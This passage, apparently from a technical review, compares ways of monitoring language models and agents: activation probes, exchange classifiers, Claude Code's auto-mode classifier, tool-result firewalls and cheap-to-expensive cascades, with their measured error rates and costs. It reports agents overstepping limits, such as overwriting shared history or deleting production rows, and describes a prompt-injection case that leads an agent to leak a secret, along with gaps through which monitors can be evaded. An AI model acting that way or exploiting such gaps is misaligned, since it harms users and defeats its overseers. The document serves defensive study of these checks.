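Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked. The probe missed only 1.3 percent of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. As in Anthropic's system, combining the probe with a language model gave the best results. Sending about 8 percent of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the overall error below that of either check alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes for cyberattacks into production.

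Anthropic's and DeepMind's results are compatible because the companies tested different things. Anthropic's probe read every layer and covered both the prompt and the answer, while DeepMind's read one layer and only the prompt. Anthropic also cut the exchanges in its probe comparison to 20,000 tokens, whereas DeepMind's long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000. A good result on ordinary conversations therefore doesn't establish that a probe will work for an agent that reads an entire code repository. Kale and Vishwanath's probes for tool outputs had a related weakness because they partly learned where injections usually appear.

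### Who can run each check

A company that calls a hosted model can't run its own probe because it has no access to the model's activations. It couldn't use a probe from another model either, since the weights in W fit only one model's activations. If the provider runs probes, the customer benefits from them but can't set their thresholds or choose what they detect. For example, Anthropic built the classifiers in its 2026 paper to stop help with weapons, so they wouldn't prevent an assistant from revealing a company's price list.

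Such a company can still run an exchange classifier at a gateway between the application and the model, using a guard model that accepts both the prompt and the answer. It must then either hold back the answer until the check finishes or show text that it may have to cut off. It should also expect to train the guard on its own examples. Before fine-tuning, the best classifier in Mishra and colleagues' test had a precision of only 50 percent, on a test set where 3.6 percent of exchanges were harmful.

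An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can add a probe, but it needs labelled examples of the harm it wants to detect and must retrain the probe whenever it replaces the model. It can also put a check in front of its public applications. That check can use the sender's history and block obvious attacks early, while the exchange classifier or probe handles prompts whose meaning becomes clear only as the model answers.

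## Where should the check stand when the model can use tools?

When a model can use tools, a monitor has more to check than the prompt and the answer. Tool results can bring third-party text into the conversation, and tool calls can do damage before the model answers. A check can run on the user's prompt, on a tool result before the agent reads it, or on a tool call before it executes.

### One injection at each position

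In *Securing AI agents*, a post for the monitoring company Datadog, Matsuzaki follows one indirect injection through an agent. A user asks for a summary of a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report contains an instruction to fetch a stored secret and put it in the reply, and the agent has a tool that can fetch it. Matsuzaki used a dummy secret and turned blocking off so the attack would run to completion. Datadog sells the product that ran the checks in this test.

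| What the check examined | Verdict | Seconds added |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Safe | 1.83 |
| Call to fetch the report | Safe | 1.88 |
| Text of the report | Injection | 1.46 |
| Call to fetch the secret | Attempted data theft | 2.16 |
| The returned secret | Sensitive data, injection | 1.56 |
| Final answer | Data theft, jailbreak | 1.55 |

The check on the prompt correctly passed a harmless request. The attack first appears in the report's text, but a check there has to detect it among whatever else the report contains. A check on the second tool call only has to determine that summarising a report doesn't require a secret, so it doesn't need to detect the injection. For the same reason, it can also catch an agent that exceeds its authority when nobody has attacked it.

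The six checks added 10.4 seconds to one short request. The demonstration covers one openly worded attack and no harmless traffic, so it illustrates where checks can be placed but provides little evidence about their accuracy.

Some platforms don't give customers the conversation they need to judge whether a tool call fits the user's request. Matsuzaki ran the same attack on a managed agent from Amazon, where Amazon runs the agent loop and the customer's code receives only the current call's parameters. The customer can still filter what a tool returns.

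### How auto mode sorts actions

The best-documented check on tool calls is auto mode in Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic, and some turned the requests off. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, has a model make the decision instead. Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

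An action goes through up to three steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, and an ask rule sends it to the user, as Anthropic explains in its configuration guide. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, pass immediately. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project also pass, because the version control system keeps a record that the user can review.
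3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. In June 2026, 5 percent of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules that allowed nearly as much.

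The second step saves time on routine work but leaves some risk. When the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the classifier is instructed to judge what the script does. But no classifier will have judged the script if a colleague runs it later instead.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. An organisation can edit the trusted places, the blocked actions and the exceptions. By default, the March version trusted only the code repository the agent was working in. It had more than twenty blocking rules, which covered actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs and skipping a required review. The classifier is instructed to treat an action the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

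The classifier works in two stages. It first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and also the tool results, where an attacker's text is most likely to be.

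Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier receives the agent's request to send the passwords, which the user did not ask for. It never receives the file, so the injected instructions have no chance to influence its decision.

When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

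Withholding tool results from the classifier prevents it from checking where a value came from. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task with the same difficulty. The user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. Auto mode allowed a payment of 1,200 and refused payments of 0 and 0.01. But a classifier that hasn't received the notice has no basis for preferring 1,200 to 1,300, so an attacker who could alter the notice could change the payment to another plausible amount. CaMeL's labels would at least record that the figure came from an untrusted document.

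*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), by contrast, describes checks that receive the agent's full context, including its plan. This suits checks for accidental errors, such as a missing parameter. But if a language model did the checking, full context would also expose it to the agent's arguments and the attacker's text.

Anthropic has since partly worked around the problem by giving the classifier facts that ordinary software collects. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the repository. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier is told whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic added some of these facts after attacks by the research company Apollo Research. The added facts supply context without passing on the agent's reasoning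 or the contents of a web page.

None of this protects the agent, which still reads every tool result. A separate probe scans the results and, when one looks like an injection, adds a warning before passing the result to the agent. An attacker has to get past the probe or persuade the agent despite the warning, and then get the agent to make a tool call that appears to match the user's request.

The design also gives a lot of weight to the user's messages. When Sharma and colleagues put the instruction to make a tool call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Giving the message that much weight makes sense if it comes from the user, but is dangerous if an application pastes a customer's email into the same field.

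Teams of agents inherently have this problem because a subagent receives its instructions from another agent, in the place where a user's message would normally be. The classifier therefore checks a task when one agent delegates it, while the user's own request is still available for comparison. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case an injection diverted it. If the classifier flags the work, it adds a warning but doesn't discard the work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar gap between agents that each ran under CaMeL.

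### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of tool calls. The first was 10,000 ordinary calls from its own employees. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data outside, many of them disguised.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
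|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because the first stage alone would interrupt one in twelve harmless calls.

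The 17 percent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Nine were missed, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent (by Wilson's method). The true rate could therefore be close to the one for synthetic data theft or five times as high. The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are a fair sample of overeager actions, but Anthropic could include only those that somebody had noticed.

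The false-positive rate is much better established, at least for Anthropic's own programmers. Most denials could still be mistakes. If one call in a thousand were dangerous and the classifier caught 83 percent of those calls, only about one denial in six would be correct.

Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a customer that uses auto mode, include a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. It might be, but with a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent and independent errors, a session of 26 harmless calls would also have a 10 percent chance of at least one denial.

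### Why the misses concern consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as sufficient. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent tried to overwrite the history of the shared copy. The classifier identified the overwriting but treated the clean-up request as permission for it. In other cases, the classifier treated a user's earlier approval of one similar action as general approval.

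Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but hasn't found a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A better model may not solve this completely either. A command's effect can usually be worked out from its text, but consent depends on what a person meant by a short and often vague sentence. Some users who ask for a cleanup do want the history overwritten. A stricter classifier would block them too, and a more lenient one would let the agent overwrite history for users who didn't want that. When the user hasn't said enough, the only reliable remedy is to ask them.

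Anthropic's auto mode now has a category of hard denials for the worst outcomes, including sending code or secrets to outside destinations. The classifier is supposed to block these actions even if the user requests them, and a user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### What happens after a denial

The session continues after a denial. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not try to bypass the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, the decision goes back to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

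This is why auto mode can tolerate low precision. A false alarm usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, whereas an alert in a security team's queue takes up an analyst's time. But the agent can use the extra attempts to get a dangerous action through. If it tried three versions of such an action and each had an independent 17 percent chance of passing, at least one would pass 43 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since similar attempts tend to get similar verdicts.

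The system also needs a rule for when the check returns no verdict. Anthropic says Claude Code denies an action if the check on Anthropic's server times out. Cloudflare's firewall allows the request when it gets no verdict, unless the customer adds a rule to block it.

Most benchmarks don't show whether an agent recovers from a block. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oracle system with separate detectors for prompts, tool results and tool calls, and compares several defences on the same test case. A user asked for a summary of recent research, and someone had added an instruction to call a malicious tool. MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, so the agent did nothing. A competing system blocked only the malicious call, but the agent never went back to the research. With a third defence, which marks the input as untrusted, the agent ran one of the two tools it needed.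 All three defences scored the same for preventing the attack.

In another of their examples, a guard wrongly blocked a message carrying a database query result from one agent to another. The receiving agent sent the scheduled email anyway and told the recipient that the data was unavailable. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so we can't tell from them how often such failures happen, but they illustrate why an organisation should count finished tasks as well as stopped attacks.

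### Are people better at this?

Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. During the task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

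The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so a person paying this level of attention makes a poor second check.

People might pay more attention to their own systems than the testers did, since the testers had no production database to lose. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than an agent's own overreach, which tends to resemble something the user asked for. The comparison didn't count harmless commands that either side refused, so it measures only recall. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

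In real use, people now approve 97 percent of permission requests. This is consistent with inattention but doesn't prove it, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. Users reject a larger share, 39 percent, of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. People may judge more carefully when asked one question about the whole plan than when asked a hundred about single commands.

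In a second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

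These sessions involve real work, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier, which would make manual review look worse than it is. Many may also have had broad allow rules, so they would never have been asked to approve some of the harmful commands.

The percentages also refer to flagged sessions, not to all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063 percent of manual sessions and 0.072 percent of auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. These rates are invented because Anthropic doesn't give the real ones. The experiment is therefore the better evidence that a classifier outperforms a tired reviewer, and the session data adds only modest support.

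### How much auto mode leaves open

An agent that ignores an injection never proposes the harmful call, so an ordinary test doesn't show whether the check would have blocked that call. Sharma and colleagues took 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and, for each, tested several defences on calls that the task didn't need. They calculated the weighted share of these calls that each defence would allow, counting a needless read of the user's own data once and an irreversible payment to a stranger 27 times.

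Auto mode scored 0.30, and the four other defences scored between 0.08 and 0.13. A list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, scored 0.36. Auto mode allowed all the calls needed for 74 of 581 attacks.

However, auto mode interfered very little with legitimate work. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 92.4 to 89.0 percent, and auto mode refused at most 3 percent of the optional calls that a task authorized. One of the tighter defences reduced task completion by 35 to 46 percentage points. But Progent, which has a model write a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and revise it as results arrive, scored 0.10 with no loss in task completion when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the lists. The agents and test runs differed, so this isn't an exact comparison, but it suggests that rules written for a single task should be applied before the classifier.

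The score measures whether auto mode stops every unnecessary action, but Anthropic built it to stop destructive and irreversible actions and those aimed outside the user's environment. AgentDojo's tasks also involve banking, travel and office work, whereas the product is for programming. Sharma and colleagues could only test calls that Claude agreed to propose, and they presented each one without the earlier steps. The result is still a reason not to use a general check for danger in place of narrow permissions.

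### Cleaning the tool result

A check on tool results can rewrite them as well as flag them. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues place a language model on each side of the tool to rewrite its inputs and outputs.

The input firewall checks the tool call. It reads the user's task, the tool's description and the arguments of the proposed call, and removes any private information the tool doesn't need. The tool then runs with the reduced arguments. The output firewall reads the user's task and the tool's result, removes any instruction unrelated to the task, and passes on the rest in the same format. Neither firewall needs special training, and both can work with any agent.

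Rewriting a tool result instead of blocking all of it lets the agent keep the useful content. If a supplier's email contains both the delivery date and an injection, the agent still gets the date. The table gives the percentages for AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. The figures for CaMeL come from its own developers.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
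|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| ProtectAI detector | 41.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Input firewall | 70.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Output firewall | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Both firewalls | 58.4 | 58.6 | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 53.6 | 54.5 | 0.0 |

The output firewall alone gave the best combination of security and task completion. The input firewall helped mainly against attacks that try to send private data out, and it often removed details the task needed. Adding it to the output firewall stopped no more attacks and, when there was no attack, reduced the share of completed tasks by about 16 percentage points.

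On τ-bench, the output firewall reduced the attack success rate from 56 percent to zero. The tools in the other two benchmarks take no arguments that could be filtered, so the researchers tested only the output firewall there. Attack success fell from 8.3 to 0.3 percent on InjecAgent and from 69 to 16 percent on Agent Security Bench. The paper's summary claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, but some attacks still succeeded on these two.

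Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the output firewall raised no false alarms in their error analysis. But when they examined nine harmless tasks that the agent completed less often with the firewall, they attributed two of the failures to the firewall removing necessary content and the other seven to the agent. The firewall also makes the system produce 2.67 times as many output tokens, presumably because it has to reproduce every tool result.

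### What the perfect scores say about the benchmarks

A short instruction to an ordinary model matched or beat much more complicated defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that this pointed to problems with the benchmarks, and looked for the causes.

In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. In others, the scoring marks the task as failed because the agent sent one extra message. After the researchers corrected such errors, an undefended agent completed 72 percent of its tasks under one standard attack, up from 61 percent.

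Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hasn't chosen them, and counts their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 74 to 9 percent. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The researchers recommend against using either benchmark's results to evaluate security.

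The corrections to AgentDojo also make the output firewall look less attractive. With no attack, the firewall lowered task completion by about 15 percentage points on the corrected version, compared with 9 on the original. Under attack, the agent completed about 72 percent of its tasks with or without the firewall, so the firewall no longer appeared to help it get work done. The firewall still reduced the attack success rate from 34 percent to nearly zero. The margins of error are wide, and some of the figures for the two versions come from different attacks.

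The attacks were also too easy. The researchers wrote harder ones that disguise an injection as ordinary information about the data, then had a language model refine them against each defence. On AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, the attacks' success rate against the output firewall rose from 0 to 30 percent. The researchers now recommend the firewall as a simple baseline for comparing other defences rather than as a complete solution.

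### Combining the positions

The output firewall and auto mode's classifier cover different failures. Cleaning a tool result won't stop an agent from deleting too much on its own initiative, and a check on tool calls can't prevent an injection that causes harm without a tool call, such as text that makes the agent give the user a false summary.

Kachuee and colleagues' results on one benchmark illustrate the second gap. The benchmark plants distracting puzzles in search results to make the agent waste computation. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, these attacks succeeded 34.5 percent of the time without a defence and never with the three detectors. The attack arrives in a tool result and contains no request for a tool call, so the detector for tool results probably stopped it. The researchers didn't confirm this by switching off the detectors one at a time.

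Across all six benchmarks, the three detectors reduced attack success from 27.1 to 7.8 percent. Part of that gain comes from a version of Agent Security Bench. But on a benchmark in which one compromised agent passes instructions to others, they only reduced it from 24.0 to 23.8 percent. Adding a semantic check on the messages between agents, based on a written description of each agent's role, reduced it to 12.0 percent. Fixed rules about message formats and which agents may contact each other did little by themselves, since a compromised agent can send harmful text along a permitted route. For a team of agents, the messages between them are therefore a fourth position to check.

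## Can cheap checks choose which traffic gets the expensive one?

Using a language model to judge traffic at every observation point takes a lot of time and money. The six checks in Matsuzaki's demonstration added more than ten seconds to one request. A cascade reduces the expense by running a cheap filter on everything and forwarding only some items to an expensive check. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first layer rejected the vast majority of negative examples. In that setting nobody was altering the objects to evade the first layer, but an attacker can choose wording that is new to the filter.

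### What a cascade costs

Let c₁ be the cost of filtering one item, c₂ the cost of the expensive check, and e the share of items that the filter forwards, or escalates. Every item incurs c₁, and a share e of them also incurs c₂:

cost per item = c₁ + e·c₂

Suppose the filter costs a third as much as the expensive check and forwards 10 percent of the traffic, roughly the proportions in the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic. If running the expensive check on all traffic costs 3 units, running the filter on all of it costs 1 and checking the forwarded traffic adds 0.3. The total of 1.3 is 57 percent lower, but the filter accounts for 77 percent of it. Halving the forwarded traffic would only reduce the total to 1.15, while halving the filter's cost would reduce it to 0.8.

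The cascade is cheaper than the expensive check alone only if e is less than 1 − c₁/c₂. This is easy to overlook when the expensive check isn't very expensive. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) put Jev, one of the models in the eBay study, in front of a language model that reviewed requests for harm. Jev forwarded 65.6 percent of the requests, and Li first reported a saving of 23.9 percent. That figure left out the cost of running Jev, about a fifth of the cost of a review. Including it reduced the saving to 4.3 percent.

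In the formula, c₂ has to be the average cost of reviewing the items that the filter forwards. Using the average for all requests would predict a saving of about 14 percent (0.20 + 0.656 = 0.856), which is too high because the forwarded requests cost more than average to review and accounted for about 76 percent of the reviewer's cost. When Li lowered the threshold so that Jev forwarded more, the cascade cost 4.7 percent more than the reviewer alone. The cascade did save time, because Jev released between 34 and 41 percent of requests in about 0.3 seconds each, while a review took several seconds.

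Some systems reduce e by reusing earlier verdicts. In Yang's simulation, this cut the share of actions sent to the judge from 50 to 44 percent. But when attacks are rare, e is almost equal to the filter's false-positive rate. A rate of 10 percent would be far too high for blocking, but it can be acceptable in a cascade, where a false alarm leads to one more check rather than a refused request.

### How the errors combine

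Let T₁ be the share of attacks that the filter forwards, and T₂ the share of those forwarded attacks that the expensive check flags. Then:

recall of the cascade = T₁ · T₂

Recall can't exceed T₁, since T₂ is at most 1. The expensive check can't flag an attack it never receives, however good it is. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the first stage let through 6.6 percent of the overeager actions before the second stage ran.

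False-positive rates multiply in the same way, and this is the main benefit of a second check. Suppose the filter forwards 90 percent of attacks and 10 percent of harmless items, and the expensive check flags 95 percent of the attacks and 1 percent of the harmless items it receives. The cascade has a recall of 85.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. If one item in a thousand is an attack, 46 percent of the cascade's alerts are correct. The expensive check alone would have a recall of 95 percent, but only 9 percent of its alerts would be correct.

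This example assumes that the expensive check's errors are independent of the filter's. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, warns that two checks that use the same model family and differ only in their prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. If the expensive check repeats all the filter's mistakes, it confirms every false alarm, so it adds nothing. The study recommends a second check that differs in some important way, such as its provider or the evidence it uses.

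A shared model family doesn't always cause this problem. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a cascade on legal contracts containing prompt injections. Claude Haiku 4.5 read every contract, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 checked those that Haiku flagged. Opus removed all the false alarms without dismissing any of the attacks Haiku had found. In a separate control group of harmless documents, the share flagged fell from 80 percent to zero. The cascade cost 0.02 cents more per document than Haiku alone, while Opus alone cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade.

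The researchers also tried the simpler option of counting only the documents on which Haiku was at least 95 percent confident. Recall fell from 90.0 to 84.4 percent, and Haiku still flagged 65 percent of the control group. The stronger model could recognise harmless text that Haiku confidently mistook for an attack, but it never received the 10 percent of attacks that Haiku missed.

### Upwind's three stages

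Upwind, a cloud security company, uses a cascade to check the requests that reach its customers' servers. Most of these requests have nothing to do with a language model. Upwind's *Building Trusted LLM Security Operations with NVIDIA Nemotron* describes three stages:

1. A small classifier uses the structure and language of each request to decide whether it is meant for a language model. This takes less than a millisecond, and all other requests skip the remaining stages.
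2. An NVIDIA model turns each of the remaining requests into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then classifies the embedding as harmless or malicious. Upwind tried several embedding models and chose one trained on code, which it found good at separating attacks from harmless prompts.
3. For a small subset of high-risk or doubtful cases, a language model with 30 billion parameters acts as a judge. Additional software restricts its answer to a fixed set of categories, and the judge also gives security staff an explanation.

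Upwind, which sells the cascade, reports 99.88 percent for the first stage and about 95 percent precision in detecting malicious prompts. It doesn't report recall on malicious prompts, the base rate, the test data or the share of requests that reach the judge, so a customer can't calculate the cascade's cost or how many attacks it would miss.

Upwind describes the 99.88 percent as accuracy in one place and as precision in another. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 requests are meant for a language model. With an accuracy of 99.88 percent, the classifier makes 12 errors. If all 12 are prompts that it mistakes for ordinary traffic, 2.4 percent of prompts get no semantic check. If the figure is precision, it doesn't limit how many prompts the classifier could miss. A company that knows which of its web addresses lead to a model could avoid this uncertainty by using a list of those addresses instead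 of the classifier.

If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, 95 percent precision would require a false-positive rate of at most about 0.005 percent, a tenth of the refusal rate of Anthropic's final cascade. Upwind's test more likely contained a much larger share of attacks.

### GuardChain on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design in much more detail in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* Their system, GuardChain, screens prompts for jailbreaks.

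GuardChain first checks each prompt with regular expressions that match known signs of attack. If the patterns don't decide the outcome, the prompt goes to LightGBM, a classifier built from many small decision trees that runs on a CPU. LightGBM scores the prompt from 0 to 1 using the frequencies of words and letter sequences, along with features such as length and punctuation. GuardChain blocks the prompt if the score is above 0.65, allows it if the score is below 0.35, and otherwise forwards it to Mamba, a small language model that runs on a GPU.

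The researchers collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources and created three tests. In the familiar test, the training and test prompts came from the same sources. In the unfamiliar test, they trained LightGBM on four sources and tested it on the other five. In the disguised test, they altered the familiar prompts with swapped letters, misspellings and invisible characters. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

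| Test | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | Full cascade | Prompts reaching Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.911 | 1.9% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.412 | 0.981 | 0.573 | 20.3% |
| Disguised | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.942 | 3.8% |

On familiar prompts, LightGBM made the final decision on 80 percent of the traffic and the patterns on another 18 percent, so the GPU was hardly needed. But the cascade was less accurate than LightGBM alone. The patterns ran before any classifier, and no later stage could correct their decisions. If all the extra errors were false alarms, the patterns wrongly blocked about 400 of the 2,756 harmless prompts. Shire and Kim's rule-based detector had a similar weakness on harmless prompts about security.

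The unfamiliar test contained 3,196 attacks. The patterns caught one, and LightGBM caught 888 more. Without Mamba behind it, LightGBM missed the remaining 2,307, or 72 percent of the total. Majhi and colleagues describe all of these misses as confident "benign" verdicts that never reached the last stage. Their counts suggest a somewhat smaller number, because Mamba caught 397 of them when it was added, and it only received what LightGBM forwarded. The full cascade still missed 1,910 attacks, or 60 percent.

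Mamba alone caught 97.5 percent of the unfamiliar attacks, but the comparison is weaker than that figure suggests. The test had only 100 harmless prompts, and Mamba flagged 42 of them. A detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.985, slightly above Mamba's. Mamba may also have trained on prompts from the five test sources, since the researchers used the same trained model for all three tests. In an appendix, a version of LightGBM that apparently trained on all nine sources scored 0.991 on this test. Performance may therefore depend less on the type of classifier than on whether it trained on similar attacks.

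On disguised text, LightGBM scored 0.948, far above two larger models, Gemma (0.687) and DeBERTa (0.684). Majhi and colleagues present this as an advantage of lightweight classifiers, but in two appendices they report a LightGBM score of only 0.35 on the disguised test. The version with the higher score had most likely trained on disguised prompts. If so, this result also depends mainly on training data.

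The cascade saved less than the researchers estimate. They put its cost on unfamiliar traffic at $3.58 per million prompts, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone. But they counted LightGBM's cost of $2.77 per million only for the prompts it settled, and LightGBM also had to read the 20.3 percent it forwarded to Mamba. Including those raises the cascade's cost to about $4.15 (2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80) and reduces the saving from 47 to 39 percent. The cascade was also slower than Mamba alone, at 43 milliseconds per prompt compared with 24, because LightGBM takes longer on a CPU than Mamba does on a GPU.

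### Why moving the threshold doesn't cure confident errors

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 5 percent of the prompts it gives a 5 percent attack probability should be attacks. Majhi and colleagues call it "confident miscalibration" when a classifier gives attacks a probability close to zero. LightGBM learns which words and letter sequences tend to appear in attacks. If a new kind of attack contains none of them, the classifier has no evidence of harm and scores the prompt like an ordinary question. The cascade then treats that low score as evidence that the prompt is safe.

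Most cascades forward items that score near the threshold, on the assumption that the classifier's mistakes fall there. Widening the band of forwarded scores catches more of those mistakes. When Majhi and colleagues forwarded scores between 0.35 and 0.65 instead of between 0.45 and 0.55, F1 on unfamiliar attacks rose from 0.478 to 0.573. In their appendix on disguised text, they widened the band to 0.15 to 0.85. F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.65, but the share of prompts sent to Mamba also rose, from 3.6 to 34.4 percent.

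Changing the threshold moves the cutoff but doesn't change how the cheap check ranks prompts. If an attack has the same score as thousands of harmless prompts, any threshold that forwards the attack also forwards them. An organisation can reach full recall by forwarding everything, but running both checks on every prompt costs more than running the expensive check alone.

Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities using labelled examples, usually has the same limit because it preserves the ranking. It also requires examples of the relevant attacks. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) points out that training a model to be well calibrated can't guarantee good calibration on different traffic, and recommends validating thresholds separately for each task.

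Another approach is to train a separate model to predict when the filter is wrong. The router in *SafeRoute* (2025) learns to recognise prompts on which a small guard model makes a mistake and a larger one doesn't. On most of the study's benchmarks, it found these prompts much more accurately than methods based on the small model's uncertainty.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this kind of prediction on datasets that the predictor hadn't trained on. The best methods prompt a language model with examples and ask it whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. They were right 10 to 26 percentage points more often than a baseline that always trusted the guardrail. The benefit generally shrank as the guardrail became more accurate. These methods also needed much more computation than the alternatives, and in a cascade that computation is part of c₁.

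A router can also fail on unfamiliar text. Majhi and colleagues trained one on LightGBM's scores and a few features of the prompt. On familiar traffic, it did slightly better than a fixed band and forwarded only 1.1 percent of prompts. On disguised text, it forwarded 0.4 percent, and its F1 was 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the fixed band. It had learned from undisguised prompts that LightGBM's confident verdicts were usually correct.

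### The same failure in web traffic

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied this failure in attacks on ordinary websites, where they could test filters against a large body of real traffic. They took requests recorded while people browsed 692 websites and inserted known attacks from seven families into some of them. They then left each family in turn out of the data used to train the filters and set the thresholds, and counted how many of its attacks each filter would forward. A filter could forward at most about 5 percent of harmless requests.

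The clearest failures involved path traversal, in which a request manipulates a file path to reach files that the website isn't meant to share. ModernBERT, a small language model, forwarded 99.8 percent of these attacks when its training data included others of the same kind. Without such examples, it forwarded 50 to 81 percent across ten training runs, even though they all used the same data and settings. In those runs, it gave 37 to 60 percent of the attacks a probability below 5 percent of being malicious.

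None of the three standard recalibration methods tested removed the confident errors. A simpler model based on letter sequences ranked the unfamiliar attacks hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.553, so no choice of threshold would help much. Measuring how far a request lay from the training data helped ModernBERT a little. In one training run, the share of path traversal attacks it forwarded rose from 81 to 87 percent.

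The researchers did not train Jev on web attacks, and it forwarded 99 percent of the path traversal attacks. They estimate that running Jev on every request would cost about $93,000 a year for a service with ten million requests a day. Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, forwarded about as many attacks but would cost $614,000. Asking Jev one question per request instead of five would lower its cost to about $72,000.

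To reduce the cost further, Kisielewicz and colleagues put an even cheaper filter in front of Jev and had it forward the most suspicious 20 percent of traffic. This would lower Jev's bill from $93,000 to roughly $19,000 a year, not counting the cost of the filter. But the share of path traversal attacks that still got through to the end of the cascade depended heavily on the filter:

| Filter in front of Jev | Unfamiliar path traversal attacks escalated |
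|---|---|
| Letter-sequence model | 19% |
| ModernBERT | 79% |
| OWASP Core Rule Set | 97% |
| None, Jev reads everything | 99% |

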